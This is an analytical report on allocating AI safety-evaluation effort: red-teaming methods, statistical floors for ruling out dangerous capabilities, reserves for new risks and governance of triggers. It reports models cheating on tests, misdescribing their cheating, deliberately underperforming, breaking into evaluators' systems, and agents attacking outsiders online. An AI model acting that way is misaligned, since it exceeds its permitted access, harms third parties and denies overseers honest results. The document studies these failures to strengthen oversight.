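In open-ended expert probing, specialists receive a model and few instructions. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) reports that testers of GPT-4o's speech feature found it sometimes imitated the user's own voice. A benchmark would have missed this unless its designers had already thought of it. Microsoft's red team makes the same argument in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), and uses probing to define new categories of harm that it can then measure.

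Even open-ended testing depends on what testers are told to look for. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, gave an AI attacker 45 versions of real instructions and ran 22,500 attacks. Very broad and very specific descriptions of the risk both led to more successful attacks than descriptions in between. Instructions that explicitly defined harm were associated with fewer successes. The experiment counted successful attacks on named harms, so it doesn't show which instructions best help testers find unnamed ones. Short sessions with experts would miss harms that build up over months, such as emotional reliance.

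Evaluators can also reread transcripts of past tests. Hamin and Edelman of CAISI searched old transcripts with an AI tool and found models cheating. On one internal set of hacking tasks, at least 4.8% of the transcripts contained a success that came from cheating, such as crashing a server instead of exploiting the intended flaw. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested sometimes tried to cheat. When asked, the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it, so reviewers have to check the models' actions.

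One of AISI's cases was an early warning. A mistake had made a hacking task impossible to solve, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's test systems. AISI secured those systems further and published the case on 21 July 2026. Four days later, agents in another test began targeting outsiders on the open internet. AISI had noticed that an agent might go outside its task when it got stuck, but had secured only its own systems.

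Bounties pay outsiders to find problems. In 2021 Twitter ran one on bias in its automatic photo cropping, and the winning entry showed that the software favoured faces that looked younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned. *FLARE-AI* (2026) describes newer programmes at Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, but OpenAI's concentrates on security flaws and Anthropic's is by invitation only, so someone who noticed a new kind of emotional harm might have nowhere to claim a reward. In November 2024 AISI offered a bounty for new evaluations, rewarding people for working out how to test for a danger.

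An outside evaluator can best start with transcripts, because it already has them. Data from real usage covers many more situations, but developers hold it. Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, as a substitute. Their estimates of how often models misbehaved were typically off by a factor of 2.4 with WildChat, compared with 1.75 with recent private data. The WildChat estimates are still accurate enough to help an outsider choose what to examine next.

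Writing down what nobody is testing helps, whatever method the evaluator uses. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) provides a checklist for designers to name the risks they exclude and explain how they will find and add new ones. An evaluator with such a list can't later redefine the categories to make it look as if the tests covered a failure they missed.

### What a floor has to buy

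A floor is the minimum testing effort reserved for each listed risk area. It is useful only if it allows enough testing to answer a question, such as whether a model can do a certain dangerous task.

Suppose the model succeeds on each attempt with probability p. The chance that it fails n independent attempts in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a success rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence, an evaluator needs that chance to be no more than 5% when p is 1%:

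0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The evaluator therefore needs 299 attempts without a success to rule out a success rate of 1%. Ruling out 10% takes only 29 such attempts, while 0.1% takes 2,995. If the model succeeds once, the evaluator needs 473 attempts in total to rule out 1%. To rule out 1% in each of six risk areas, with 95% confidence that all six conclusions are right, the evaluator needs 477 attempts without a success in each area.

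In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi found that several widely cited evaluations had too few trials to support their claims that a capability was absent. They propose checking results as they arrive, which can reduce the number of trials by up to 40% on average when the capability is absent. This reduction applies to larger tests that allow for a few successes. It can't shorten the run of 299 trials, because stopping sooner would break the 95% guarantee.

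The price of this floor varies widely. At about $10 a run, 299 attempts at one of AISI's short cyber tasks would cost around $3,000. The same number of attempts at Zero Energy, at $168 a run, would cost about $50,000. In the laboratory trial of novices, 77 people had access to AI, and even if all of them had failed, the trial would have ruled out only success rates above about 4%. Evaluators who gave every area the same percentage of the budget would therefore get a firm answer in some areas and learn almost nothing in others.

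AISI's July incident shows that a few clean runs are weak evidence that a model will behave properly. According to AISI, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35. The other five models took none in their combined 44 runs, an average of about nine runs each. Nine clean runs rule out only a rate of unauthorised actions above 28%. The runs also weren't fully independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

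Even 299 clean attempts apply only to this model, on this task, with this much help. An attacker might use more computing power, better tools or a different approach. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists other assumptions that must hold before a model's failure on a test can count as evidence of safety. The test task must be one that a dangerous model could not fail, and the evaluators must have drawn out the model's full ability. For future models, there must also be a large enough gap between the first warning signs and the dangerous ability. Barnett and Thiergart consider many of these assumptions impossible to justify at present. A floor therefore has to cover new attempts on each major model and some work on making the attempts harder.

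A success rate below 1% can also be dangerous if it is easy to try many times. At 0.9%, someone who tries 100 times has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Holding some effort back

A floor only guarantees effort for risk areas already on the list. To test a new one, an evaluator needs a reserve of effort left unassigned at the start of a period.

The earlier example had three dangers worth 8, 4 and 2, with 10 units of effort and tests of equal quality (a = 0.3). Suppose an unlisted fourth danger worth 16 appears after the evaluator sets the shares in January. If the evaluator had known about it then, the best split would have been 5.6 units for the new danger, 3.3 for the one worth 8, 1.0 for the one worth 4 and none for the one worth 2, which would have yielded 19.2.

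The evaluator reserves 2 units and divides the other 8 among the listed areas (about 5.0, 2.7 and 0.4), which yields 8.6. Spending the reserve on the new danger adds 16 × (1 − exp(−0.3 × 2)) = 7.2.

| Plan | Yield from listed areas | Yield from new area | Total | Share of best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old best split | 9.6 | 0 | 9.6 | 50% |
| Split equally among the three listed areas | 8.8 | 0 | 8.8 | 46% |
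| Hold back 2 units and spend them on the new danger | 8.6 | 7.2 | 15.8 | 83% |
| Know about the new danger from the start | 6.1 | 13.1 | 19.2 | 100% |

The equal split, which protected well against wrong weights, is no protection here, because it still gives the new danger nothing.

If no new danger appears, or one appears but nobody notices it, the reserve stays unused and the yield is 8.6 instead of 9.6, a loss of about 10%. The reserve is worthwhile on average when the chance that a new danger appears and the evaluator notices it in time exceeds 0.98 / 7.2, or about 14%. If a danger this large appears in three years out of ten, the evaluator has to catch it at least 45% of the time. For a new danger worth only 4, the combined chance would have to exceed 54%.

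Holding back 3 units would raise the result to 91% of the best, but would reduce it by 16% in a quiet year. An evaluator can avoid most of this loss by releasing the rest of the reserve to the listed areas near the end of the period, provided that staff can still use it well. Money released late can easily be spent on computing power but may be useless for a laboratory trial.

These figures assume that tests for the new danger work immediately. If building a test takes one unit of effort, the reserve adds 4.1 instead of 7.2. If it takes both units, the reserve adds nothing this year, but the test will be ready for the next.

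### What it costs to switch

An evaluator who could move effort freely would hardly need a reserve. If the new danger appeared halfway through the year, with 5 of the 10 units left, moving all 5 to it would bring the total to 18.9, or 98% of the best total.

The case for a reserve depends on how much effort is lost in moving it between areas. If half of the moved effort is lost, moving it achieves 78% of the best total, compared with 83% for the reserve. The two plans are equal when about 40% is lost.

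How much AI evaluators lose by moving resources between risk areas depends on what they move. Computing power can go to another area the same day. An engineer who builds environments for agents can probably help several teams. Most specialists can't change field, and a simulated company network is useless for studying manipulation. New staff may need security clearances before they can see the relevant threats, and money in one of the European Commission's contracts has to stay within its risk area. The AI Security Institute also relies on different partners for different risks, such as the National Cyber Security Centre for hacking and the Home Office and police for crime, so a new risk area may need new partners as well as new tests.

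Nobody has published a systematic study of how long test suites take to build, but individual cases give some idea.

| Work | Starting point | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's flattery tests | A known problem in an existing product | One week until under way |
| AISI's test for unauthorised attacks on software projects | The July 2026 incident | Two months |
| AISI's Zero Energy range | An experienced cyber team | Five months |
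| OpenAI's emotional reliance tests | Existing research | Over five months |
| AISI's fraud and cybercrime framework | A new risk area | Seven to ten months |
| Laboratory trial with novices | A new trial design | Over a year |

The times for the July incident and the fraud framework come from the dates on AISI's blog, and the work may have been usable some time before it was published. Still, the fast cases all began with a clear example of the failure and a team that already knew the subject. Starting in a new field took longer, so if an evaluator waits for an alarm before using its reserve, the testing may come too late for that year's models.

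Shared tools save some of the work of testing a new risk area. AISI released Inspect, a framework for running evaluations, in 2024, and later added tools for isolating agents, reading transcripts and deciding when to stop a test. In June 2026 it also published parts of the software behind its own evaluations. A team entering a new area doesn't have to rebuild these tools, but they don't supply a realistic crime, a safe laboratory task or an expert who can judge the answers. Paying a specialist in each neglected area to keep a small test up to date may therefore be a better use of the reserve than holding it all as money.

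### When to move effort, and who decides

An evaluator can agree in advance which events will release the reserve. This avoids an argument during a crisis and lets teams know when they might lose staff.

| Trigger | Example | First response |
|---|---|---|
| A model nears a threshold | Early evidence in August 2026 that Astra might reach OpenAI's Critical level | Run more and harder tests before release |
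| A test stops separating the best models | Two OpenAI models solved Zero Energy in every run they completed | Stop repeating it and build a harder one |
| An incident | AISI's agents targeted outsiders in July 2026 | Check whether other models do the same |
| A surprising result | A model tried to break into AISI's test systems | Have a specialist spend a week investigating |

The effort an evaluator moves to a possible risk should match the strength of the evidence. A single odd transcript justifies a week of someone's time, and a confirmed pattern in several models may justify the whole reserve. AISI's response to its July incident shows why moving effort can be useful. On 28 September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software projects in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI's own new tests had shown Astra staying within its limits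 better than GPT-5.6 Sol, so without AISI's test the public would have seen only the reassuring result.

The person who decides should control the reserve and should not lead any team competing for it. In the 2026 incidents, OpenAI's on-call staff let an evaluation continue after an alert, while AISI stopped every run once its security team raised the alarm. Stopping a test is easier than moving a budget, but both decisions go better when someone outside the affected team can make them. A team leader could approve a week's check, and the director could decide on anything larger within a fixed time, such as two weeks. The director could give a written reason for refusing a request, so that others can later see which warnings the organisation ignored.

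Triggers can be gamed. A team leader who wants more staff can describe an ordinary result as surprising. A model can also distort the result by deliberately underperforming, or by cheating to get a score that suggests an ability it lacks. AISI reports that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Requiring a second kind of evidence before moving a lot of testing effort, such as a transcript review to confirm a score, makes both problems less likely. Gathering that evidence takes time, so the first small check should need only one kind.

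Reserves tend to get used for ordinary work, as the Pentagon's war account was. A director under pressure can always find a listed area that needs two more people. Publishing the size of the reserve and how it was used would make this harder to hide. A fixed release date also helps, because teams that know they will eventually get the unused part have less reason to fight for it early.

The most serious objection is that constantly changing tests destroys trend data. AISI could recognise the jump in hacking ability in April 2026 only because it had run comparable tests for years. If it replaced its tests after every alarm, it would know a lot about current models but very little about how fast they were improving. An evaluator can reduce this problem by keeping a small core of tests unchanged and drawing the effort for them from the floor. It can also run each new test on older models, as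 AISI did with Astra's predecessors, so that a new risk area has trend data from the start. This requires access to the older models, so evaluators have a reason to ask developers to keep them accessible after they leave the market.
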